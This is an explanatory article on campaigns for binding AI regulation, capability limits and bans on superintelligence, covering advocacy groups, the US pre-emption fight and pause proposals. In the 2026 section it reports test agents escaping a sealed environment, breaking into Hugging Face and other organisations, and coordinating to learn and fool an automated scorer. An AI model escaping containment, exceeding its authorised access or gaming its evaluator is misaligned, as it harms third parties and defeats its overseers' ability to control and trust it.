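# Campaigns for strong AI regulation, capability limits and public control

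## What the campaigns demand and who runs them

Campaigns for strong AI regulation seek to subject artificial intelligence to enforceable law, limit how powerful it may become, or put it under public authority. They are run by advocacy groups, unions, religious leaders and politicians, and took their present shape in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to halt their biggest training projects for six months. In May a Dutch software entrepreneur, Joep Meindertsma, founded the protest group PauseAI in Utrecht, taking its name from the letter. Some groups that have since taken up the cause agree with PauseAI about very little.

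### The terms

Most of the campaigns target a small number of products, known as frontier models. These are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and can write software, answer medical questions and plan trips. Developers make one by running huge amounts of text and other data through a program and adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called parameters, until the output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually given as a power of ten. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would need nearly four months to perform 10^25.

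Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Politicians sometimes add further conditions. When Bernie Sanders, the left-wing US senator, proposed to outlaw it in September 2026, he described a mind smarter than any human and also "capable of operating independently beyond our control", as quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. An AI that was smarter than any human but reliably obeyed its owners might not fit that description.

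One feared route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI that then does the same. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) called this hypothetical in September, but employees of the leading AI companies had written in July that some firms may be close to automating all AI research.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of humans permanently losing control over their future. The worry about AI arises because a frontier model's behaviour comes out of its training, and nobody writes it line by line. For that reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, treats "alignment" (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) as far from guaranteed.

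Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* lists several present harms of AI: job cuts, companies taking artists' work without permission, badly paid and often traumatising work preparing training data, and data centres that use as much electricity as some countries. Other present harms include discrimination, surveillance and harm to children.

### Three demands

A binding rule is a legal duty that an authority or a court can enforce with penalties, such as a law that requires companies to report serious accidents to a regulator and fines them for hiding one. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, wants rules of this general kind. In its statement *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*, J.B. Branch, the group's director of federal AI policy, complained that the United States has no comprehensive AI law, no safety standards for AI companies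 and no agency able to investigate serious incidents. He called voluntary pauses "not enough" but did not ask in the statement for a limit on what companies may build.

A capability limit restricts how powerful an AI system may be, whatever anyone uses it for. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed one such limit, a ban on superintelligence. Courts would enforce it like other binding rules, but it applies to the system itself, so a company that met every reporting and testing requirement would still break it by building the forbidden system.

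Public control covers any arrangement that gives the public or its government power over AI as owner, provider or decision-maker, beyond regulating private firms. Switzerland has a working example of public provision in Apertus, a language model that two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built and released in 2025 for anyone to use. Decision-making power can also be local. Humans First, a conservative American campaign group, opposes any national or state ban on data centres but insists that "each community must be able to decide" whether to host one, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

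A campaign can demand strong regulation, capability limits or public control without demanding the other two. Public Citizen's statement calls for regulation but not for a limit on capabilities. A government could own a frontier laboratory and use it to race towards superintelligence, which would satisfy some supporters of public ownership but which PauseAI would oppose. A treaty against superintelligence could leave every existing AI product in private hands.

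PauseAI asks for strong regulation, capability limits and public control. PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty, signed by every member of the United Nations, and an international agency with the power to approve or refuse both large training runs and the release of models. Until someone can guarantee safety, nobody could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The ban would cover any general system that had more than 10^12 parameters, took more than 10^25 operations to train, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Narrow tools, such as software that reads cancer scans, would be exempt. Even a provably safe superintelligence would need strong democratic control, because it would be "too powerful to be controlled by a single company or country". That condition would rule out a nationalised laboratory as well as a private one. Companies now sell models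 well beyond GPT-4, so the proposal amounts to stopping the development of new general-purpose frontier models.

### The groups

The organisations that fear human extinction are the most closely connected to one another. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) traces several of the links. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who previously worked on wild animal welfare. Two former PauseAI activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, founded Stop AI in 2024 after a quarrel over whether protesters should break the law. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Stop AI says it removed both men in 2025, and five people now lead it jointly. PauseAI has publicly withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, saying that attacks on people's character conflict with its commitment to nonviolence.

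Other groups in this family work mainly through research and politics. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. ControlAI, whose US director is Connor Leahy, briefs members of Congress on extinction risk and asks for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a model treaty. Abecassis, writing for the institute's governance team, says it would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain research.

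Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026 and handed it over in August to Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org. It calls for an international agreement that bans developing superintelligent AI unless there is strong scientific evidence that humans can control it. Its volunteers also talk about jobs, scams and child safety, so it is hard to classify as a campaign about extinction alone.

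Accountability and rights groups focus on what companies and governments are doing with AI today. Besides Public Citizen, they include the AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that studies the power of large technology firms, and European Digital Rights, a Brussels network that pressed for bans on biometric mass surveillance while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. Unions want a say in how employers use AI. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for almost five months in 2023, partly over AI, and won contract terms that stop studios from crediting software as a writer or forcing writers to use it.

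Environmental and local groups object to data centres because of electricity bills, noise, air pollution and water use. Populist conservatives object to them too. According to the Center for AI Safety, Humans First coordinated 142 protests across 42 states on 18 July 2026. The group called building data centres without local consent an infringement of liberty. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, is on the same side as Sanders on this issue. Religious leaders have also joined the debate, and some signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 letter against superintelligence.

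Advocates of public AI object to who owns AI, and unlike the other campaigners, many of them want public bodies to build more of it for public purposes.

| Group | Main demand | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Global halt to frontier development until it is safe and under democratic control | Extinction |
| PauseAI US | Pause on frontier development until it is safe to proceed | Extinction |
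| ControlAI | Worldwide prohibition of superintelligence | Extinction |
| Stop AI | Ban on artificial general intelligence (AI about as able as humans across most tasks) | Extinction |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Treaty limiting the scale of training and some research | Extinction |
| Future of Life Institute | Prohibition of superintelligence until conditions are met | Extreme large-scale risks |
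| Humans in Control | International agreement not to build uncontrollable AI | Loss of control, with present harms |
| Public Citizen | Binding federal safeguards | Companies that answer to nobody |
| AI Now Institute | Curbs on large technology firms | Concentrated corporate power |
| European digital rights groups | Bans on intrusive uses | Surveillance and discrimination |
| Unions | A say in how employers use AI | Job loss, monitoring at work |
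| Environmental and local groups | Limits on data centres | Bills, water, pollution |
| Humans First | Local decisions on data centres | Corporate power over communities |
| Advocates of public AI | Models that public bodies own or fund | Dependence on private firms |

### Why attention surged in 2026

In April 2026 a man allegedly tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had used PauseAI's public chat server, where he had posted 34 messages by the group's count. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

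In July, an event seemed to prove the campaigners right. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of problems so hard that some may have no solution. The models worked as agents, carrying out long chains of actions on their own, and were supposed to stay inside a sealed environment. They got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

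The scale of the episode became known in August. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood Research, two outside research firms OpenAI had asked to study the episode, found 1,200 agents exchanging about 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. Some 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had at first said that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems as intended, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

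The dates mattered as much to the campaigns as the motive. The intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on the 16th without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI got in touch on the 17th as a worried customer. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until the 20th. Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, then searched its own records and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests, starting in April.

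OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test, and the damage appears to have been limited, which are reasons not to read too much into this. But the lowered safeguards do not explain why a leading AI company took a week to notice, and that failure is directly relevant to whether companies can supervise themselves.

A week after OpenAI's admission, staff at the leading companies published their own letter. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among those who signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but they did not ask for a pause.

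Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade was more than 10%, and he added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve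 alignment for superintelligence".

None of this was very new. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. But the audience was now much larger. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar farewell to OpenAI in 2024 and roughly a million for Mrinank Sharma's exit from Anthropic in February 2026. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell".

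Lichtenberg's first explanation is that the public was already angry about data centres. Polls had turned against them in February and March, so Coxon was addressing people who distrusted the industry for reasons of their own. His second is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. This can happen with true warnings as easily as false ones, so the 100 million views are not evidence for or against Coxon's warning.

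Some critics regard talk of extinction as advertising because it implies that the product is powerful. Coxon anticipated this criticism in a post that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." He also claimed that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Hubinger's reply gives this claim some support, though one colleague's frankness cannot establish what executives say in private.

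## Binding rules: what makes regulation strong

Regulation can mean anything from a promise on a company's website to a government licence. Four questions help show how strong a proposed rule is. Does the law put a duty on the company? Must the company prove its product is safe, or must someone else prove it did harm? Can an authority stop the product before release? And what is the penalty for a violation?

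### Promises, reports, lawsuits and licences

A voluntary commitment fails on all four. In 2023 fifteen AI companies promised the Biden White House, among other things, to test their models for security risks before release. No regulator could punish a company just for breaking its promise. American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so a firm that advertised tests it had never run might face legal action, but it could avoid that by promising less.

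AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action*, a chapter of the group's 2025 report on the industry, argues against relying on such promises. A year after making them, the companies could list tests they had run but could not show that the tests had reduced any risk. They had concentrated on dangers like bioweapons and neglected privacy, copyright and the exploitation of workers. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits, because in its view the model was not at the frontier. OpenAI may well have been right, but it got to decide where the frontier was, and nobody could overrule it.

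Governments can get voluntary promises faster than they can pass laws. The White House got its first ones within about four months of GPT-4's release. In Congress, eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A government that turns down voluntary commitments may therefore have nothing in place for years. But a company has most reason to break a promise when keeping it would let a rival get ahead, which may be exactly when the promise matters.

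A disclosure duty makes a company publish or report certain facts, such as what data it used for training or what accidents it has had. The duty is legally binding, and a company that hides an accident can face a fine. But a company could comply by reporting that its model was dangerous, and then go on selling it. The AI Now Institute calls transparency "necessary, but never enough". The value of disclosure depends on what other people do with the information. For instance, a hospital can decide not to buy the software, and a patient can find out that software had a part in refusing her treatment.

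Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes. The injured person usually has to show that the company was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Under strict liability she doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she still has to show that the product caused the injury. Damages can be far larger than any fine, so the threat of a lawsuit may make a company careful before anyone is hurt. Liability does little for a job applicant who never learns that software screened her out. And no court can collect more than the company and its insurers have, which limits the deterrent against a very large catastrophe.

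A licensing requirement forbids a company to release a product until an authority approves it. The usual model is medicine. In 2023 AI Now and two allied groups proposed strong pre-release requirements for large AI models, like those for new drugs, according to PYMNTS's *AI Policy Group Says Promising Self-Regulation Is Same Thing as No Regulation*.

| Rule | Legal duty? | Who must prove what? | Can an authority stop release? | Cost of a violation |
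|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | No | Nobody has to prove anything | No | Bad publicity |
| Disclosure duty | Yes, to report | The authority: that a report is missing or false | No | Usually a fine |
| Liability for harm | Yes, to compensate | The injured person: harm and its cause | Rarely | Damages, after the event |
| Licence | Yes, to get approval | The company: that the product is safe | Yes | Fines and loss of the right to sell |

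Only the licence meets every criterion, but it has problems too. Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* calls drug-style licensing for frontier AI "probably a bad idea". One difficulty is that a drug company tests a pill against a particular disease, whereas people use a general-purpose model for thousands of things, many of which its makers never thought of. Another is that a licence that applied only at release would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were taking part in an internal test. To cover that kind of accident, an authority would need powers over training or internal use.

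Regulators also have to be able to collect the penalties they impose. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, did not comply with fines under European data protection law, and it had no office or assets in the European Union to seize. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of how borders weaken a regulator.

### What the accountability groups ask for

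The AI Now Institute wrote *Zero Trust AI Governance* in 2023 with the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the campaign group Accountable Tech. "Zero trust" is a computer security term for systems that treat no user as safe by default. The paper's three principles are that governments should enforce existing laws vigorously, write bold rules that are easy to administer, and make companies prove at every stage that their systems are not harmful.

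*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) keeps this programme but makes it part of a larger argument about who owns AI. It argues that people should spend less time asking whether ChatGPT is useful and more time asking whether OpenAI's power is good for society. Because a few firms control the computers, the data and the routes to customers, the report also calls for worker organising and for breaking up large technology companies. It rejects the industry's pursuit of ever larger models but does not propose a maximum size or capability.

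Many of those rules are bright lines, prohibitions simple enough that anyone can see whether a company has broken them. AI Now would ban using AI to detect emotions, deny health insurance claims or replace public school teachers, and would ban firms from using surveillance data to set prices or wages. To enforce such a rule, an authority has to show only that the company broke it, not that anyone was harmed. AI Now trusts these prohibitions more than audits and risk assessments, which it says have often strengthened the leading companies and need a well-staffed regulator to work.

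AI Now also wants testing, but not by the companies themselves. Companies reply that only they have the expertise. METR and Redwood corrected OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face episode, which suggests that outsiders have it too, but they could do so only because OpenAI invited them in. AI Now would require companies to submit to independent testing and give testers the information they need.

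The strictest item in the programme would bar foundation models (large models on which other products are built) from power grids, nuclear facilities and the military until they had passed the established tests of safety engineering. The burden of proof would fall entirely on the supplier. This would limit a model's use rather than its capability, so the same model could still be sold for writing emails. AI Now also wants regulators to make companies delete models they trained on data they had no right to use. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has already ordered this in a few cases, including one against the photo company Everalbum. For a frontier developer, deletion could be a much heavier punishment than a fine.

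The 2025 report described AI as a bubble with no profitable use in sight and called the systems' tendency to make things up intractable. Those claims are harder to defend after the progress of 2026, but the demand for proof of safety does not depend on them. Brennan and her colleagues say their argument holds whether or not the technology works well, and if anything a more capable system gives a regulator more to ask about.

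The People's AI Action Plan of July 2025 spread these ideas to a wider group. More than 90 organisations launched it in response to the Trump administration's AI plan, which appeared the same week. Common Dreams names Friends of the Earth, National Nurses United, the racial justice group Color of Change and Public Citizen among the supporters. Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan* (2025), a listing last updated in March 2026, puts the total above 130. The plan combines a joint statement with members' separate proposals, and is not a draft law that all of them have agreed on. Public Citizen's *People’s AI Action Plan Launches to Provide Counter-Weight* complains of AI "used on us, not by us". By autumn 2026 Public Citizen was asking for something closer to a regulator.

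Unions propose a different way of stopping a product, by having employers negotiate over new technology before they bring it in. This is the first of eight priorities in AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the programme of the largest American union federation. Workers would also have a right to know what data their employer collects, to appeal against automated decisions about pay or dismissal, and to have a human review them. A nurse who thought the hospital's software was wrong could override it without risking her job. Companies would be liable for AI that harms workers or the public, with "significant financial penalties".

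A union with a good contract can therefore keep a system out of a workplace even if no regulator has looked at it. But only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, so the AFL-CIO also needs legislation. AFL-CIO's *This Is How We Build A Future That Works* (2026) describes a March 2026 summit where the federation brought workers, lawmakers and policy experts together to pursue it. The federation then joined a letter to Congress, in Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), which asked for a federal law that would be "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning states could add to the federal protections but not fall below them.

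European groups are trying to keep binding law they already have. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and loosen parts of data protection law. The Commission presented the changes as simplification, but European Digital Rights and more than a hundred other organisations opposed them. Until the duties take effect, they are no more use to an applicant rejected by the software than a voluntary commitment would be.

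### The fight over pre-emption

Pre-emption means that a national law overrides state laws. It became the central fight for American campaigners because the states were doing most of the legislating. Every state considered AI bills in 2025, and 38 adopted about 100 measures, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it would have stopped states and cities from enforcing virtually any rule aimed at AI, without any federal rules to replace them. Public Citizen counted at least 200 laws it would have blocked, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Supporters in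 the Senate shortened the moratorium to five years, tied it to federal broadband money and exempted "generally applicable" laws, which do not single out AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Donald Trump urged Congress to try again that November, and Republicans considered adding the measure to the annual defence bill, as Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* recounts. State attorneys general from both parties objected. In a letter described in JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025), they cited scams, chatbots that produce "delusional" outputs and AI tools that behave inappropriately with children, and said states needed to be able to respond quickly. Republican leaders dropped the plan in early December.

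On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he made three complaints about state laws: differing rules are hard to comply with, "particularly for start-ups"; some states push companies to build ideological bias into their models; and some regulate business outside their own borders. Because a president cannot repeal a state's law, the order created a task force to challenge such laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some broadband funds. The administration's July plan had already told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding on funding, as EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) points out.

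Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to pre-empt state law.

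By then Colorado had changed its law anyway. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued, and in May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. He was also under pressure from businesses, which had been fighting the original act since 2024. In Utah, a bill on frontier AI failed after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator.

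As of early December 2026, Congress still has not passed a law overriding state AI rules. The bill most likely to do so is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their June draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years, and that a safety group told the two lawmakers it did too little about advanced AI. In November Trahan published a revised outline based on "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones.

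It can be hard to tell whether a state or federal law is more protective. Suppose a state makes companies report accidents within three days, while federal law allows fifteen but covers more kinds of accident. Somebody would have to decide which law was more protective. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is possible. Trump could still veto it.

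### Why these groups united

*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safety laws, which listed the measure's opponents as state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, called the measure "a subsidy to Big Tech", according to StateScoop. The Future of Life Institute, which worries about superintelligence, later signed a letter to Congress with the AFL-CIO and Public Citizen.

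The main reason is probably that the moratorium threatened all of them at once. Groups worried about catastrophe stood to lose California's law on frontier models, and civil rights groups stood to lose Colorado's law on discrimination. Musicians could not be sure that Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which forbids copying a singer's voice with any technology, would survive. Legislators passed the act because of AI, but it does not mention AI, and the Institute for Law & AI says nobody knows whether a court would have counted it as generally applicable. These groups could all want to keep the laws they had without agreeing on what a good law would look like. Conservatives who cared about states' rights could join them without wanting any AI law at all.

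A serious federal bill would test this alliance much harder. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* says that almost everyone would prefer federal regulation to state regulation. If Congress offered strict rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for overriding state laws on discrimination, some safety groups might be tempted, but civil rights groups would not. AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* argues that a federal disclosure law that stopped states from going further would be as harmful as no regulation, because it would make the industry look supervised while letting it carry on as before.

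### Cost, confusion and existing law

Critics say that regulation favours large companies because they can afford the lawyers. AI Now partly agrees, because it thinks audits have helped the industry's leaders. Licensing could be worse, since a small developer would have to pay for tests and then wait for a decision while earning nothing. The strongest kind of rule may therefore work against AI Now's other aim of breaking up concentrated power. Lawmakers can reduce the problem with a compute threshold, which exempts small developers by applying a rule only above a set amount of training compute. Bright-line bans also cost small developers little. For example, a start-up with no plans to build an emotion detector pays nothing to comply with a ban on them.

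Brennan and her colleagues add that AI start-ups already depend on the largest technology firms for computing power and customers. That dependence is a good reason to doubt that removing rules would open up the market, but new rules could still do damage.

The industry's complaint about fifty different sets of state rules is stronger for some laws than for others. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argues for a single national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI had already answered the same argument in late 2025, saying that most state AI bills never pass and that the vast majority of those that do put no meaningful burden on developers. It still takes the worry seriously, because bad early rules can be hard to undo.

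Its answer draws on airline deregulation. In 1978 Congress took away the states' power over airline rates, routes and services, but let them keep their laws on airport zoning and damaged luggage. Congress had decades of experience with air travel by then, and it overrode only the state laws that conflicted with a policy it had already chosen. By the same reasoning, Congress has a good claim to regulate how companies develop frontier models, which they sell in every state, but a poor claim to decide how a local school may use them. A federal floor would solve only part of the companies' problem, since they would still have to follow any stricter state law. Some would build everything to the strictest state's standard, which would give that state influence over the rest of the country.

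Others object that existing law is enough, because fraud, discrimination and negligence are illegal whether or not a computer is involved. The campaigners partly agree, which is why "zero trust" begins with enforcing existing laws. But agencies need staff who understand the technology. AI Now Institute says that in January 2025 only the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau were known to have them, and both teams have since shrunk.

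Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes in which people challenged an AI system or the organisation behind it. The organisations denied responsibility, played down the harm, kept the workings of the system secret or made small concessions to gain time, and the challengers' victories were often partial or reversible. Some challengers won without any new AI law. British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their exam grades, and protests by Google's employees ended the company's work on a Pentagon project called Maven. The researchers picked well-documented cases for their variety, so the study cannot show how often existing law works. But it shows that results depended partly on whether people could trace a harm to a particular system and whether an authority had the power to act. Disclosure duties would help people trace harms, and legislators could give regulators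 the powers they lack.

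## Pause, ban and red line: three kinds of prohibition

Several campaigns want the law to go beyond disclosure, liability and licensing and stop some AI work altogether. A pause is a halt meant to end on a set date or when some condition is met, and a moratorium is a pause imposed by law. A ban has no end date, although a conditional ban states what would allow governments to lift it. A red line prohibits only a particular use or behaviour of AI, such as helping someone design a biological weapon.

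A conditional pause can be hard to tell from a conditional ban. When the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* reported a call for a pause, while Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported a call for a ban. The statement's supporters disagreed too. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that experts want to ban superintelligence. It also quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, as saying that this "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

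What a prohibition is called matters less than how hard it would be to meet the condition for lifting it. For example, a pause that nobody could ever end would restrict companies more than a ban that officials could lift next spring.

### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made the earliest and simplest of these demands. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and governments were to impose a moratorium only if the companies failed to arrange a pause quickly.

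The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, did not explain how to verify it. They also did not explain how to tell, before training a system, whether it would be more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using training compute as a proxy for a system's power.

The pause could have lasted longer than six months. Six months was a minimum, and the letter also contained a condition that laboratories should develop powerful systems only once people were confident that the risks would be manageable. Without that confidence by the autumn, a laboratory that followed the whole letter would have had to extend its pause. The institute defended six months as too short for other countries to catch up. It also admitted that the new regulators and other reforms it wanted would take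 longer, so the pause might have ended before the reforms it was meant to allow time for were complete.

No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. OpenAI may have been doing part of what the letter asked without agreeing to it, but outsiders had only Altman's word for that. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter asked for too little and argued for an indefinite pause.

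The letter may also have hurt the cause. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that opponents had used the letter for years to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause.

### A ban with two conditions

The 2025 Statement, a single sentence, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It gives no date and does not name a government or agency that would impose the prohibition. The Future of Life Institute now counts more than 134,000 signatures.

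It also does not cover ordinary AI. Mowshowitz, who signed, took it to cover only work with a substantial chance of leading directly to superintelligence. He expected a reasonable version of the ban to have little effect for several years, at least if its critics were right that superintelligence was far off. But the ban's scope is unclear. The Statement's preamble describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", whereas Hardin's announcement uses "most". An AI that beat everyone at science and programming but negotiated poorly might be banned under the announcement's wording but not the preamble's.

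Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, objected specifically to the conditions for lifting the ban. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The phrase "until proven safe" worried him because he could not see how existing research would continue under such a rule. To show that a very capable system is safe, researchers may need to build and study systems nearly as capable, which a broad ban could forbid. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised because he had assumed the clause was a concession to people like Ball.

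Tegmark answered that people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a good defence of starting a campaign without a finished law. It is a weaker defence of lifting the prohibition once scientists agree the technology is safe, because nobody proposed a similar condition for allowing child labour again.

### Who could lift it

The Statement does not specify which scientists have to agree. Researchers at the AI companies have the best access to the evidence, but many of them would also profit from a favourable answer. The condition is also demanding, because scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, which means trusting the people who build it as well as the method. Proof that a technique works would not be enough if researchers expected a company to skip part of it to save time.

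They would also need to agree on how safe a superintelligence must be. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove one safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. If nearly every expert put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand, some signatories would say the condition had been met, and others would be appalled.

One possible judge is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose purpose is to give every country the same evidence. In June 2026 it warned of catastrophic harm from AI, either through human misuse or from AI going wrong by itself, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The panel could report on whether researchers agree, much as climate scientists do for governments, but governments would still have to decide how to respond.

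Treaty drafts specify who would decide. Under *Article IV*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an international agency could halt a training run that showed worrying signs until the agency deemed it safe. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes that national AI safety institutes jointly decide when the risks have become unacceptable and order a pause. The Observatory's default is the opposite of the Statement's. If experts were evenly divided, the Statement would keep superintelligence illegal because there would be no consensus that it was safe, while the Observatory's treaty might leave it legal because the institutes would not have agreed that it was dangerous.

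Public buy-in raises similar problems. The Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults with the Statement. Hardin reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Axios gives the same 64% as the share who wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI, which is a much broader demand. Hardin and Axios describe the same result differently before any law depends on it, so people will argue over a poll that decides whether to lift a ban.

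It is also unclear whose buy-in counts. One signatory, who wrote *The perpetual technological cage*, signed because everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits, unless the world agreed to develop it. If the world's agreement requires every country's consent, any one country could keep the ban in place for ever. Even in a national vote, people could reject a superintelligence that scientists considered perfectly safe, for instance because they feared for their jobs. This is presumably deliberate, since safety is only one of the Statement's two conditions.

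One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Probably very few met them in advance. People showed they accepted cars by buying them, but that kind of consent comes after the product exists, which would be too late here.

### From temporary to permanent

PauseAI describes its demand on its website as "a temporary pause". But in its full proposal, it accepts that AI alignment may be unsolvable, in which case nobody should ever train the systems it wants to stop. The pause would then become a permanent ban under the same treaty text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a halt with a similar condition for ending, and says in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that meeting it "could mean decades".

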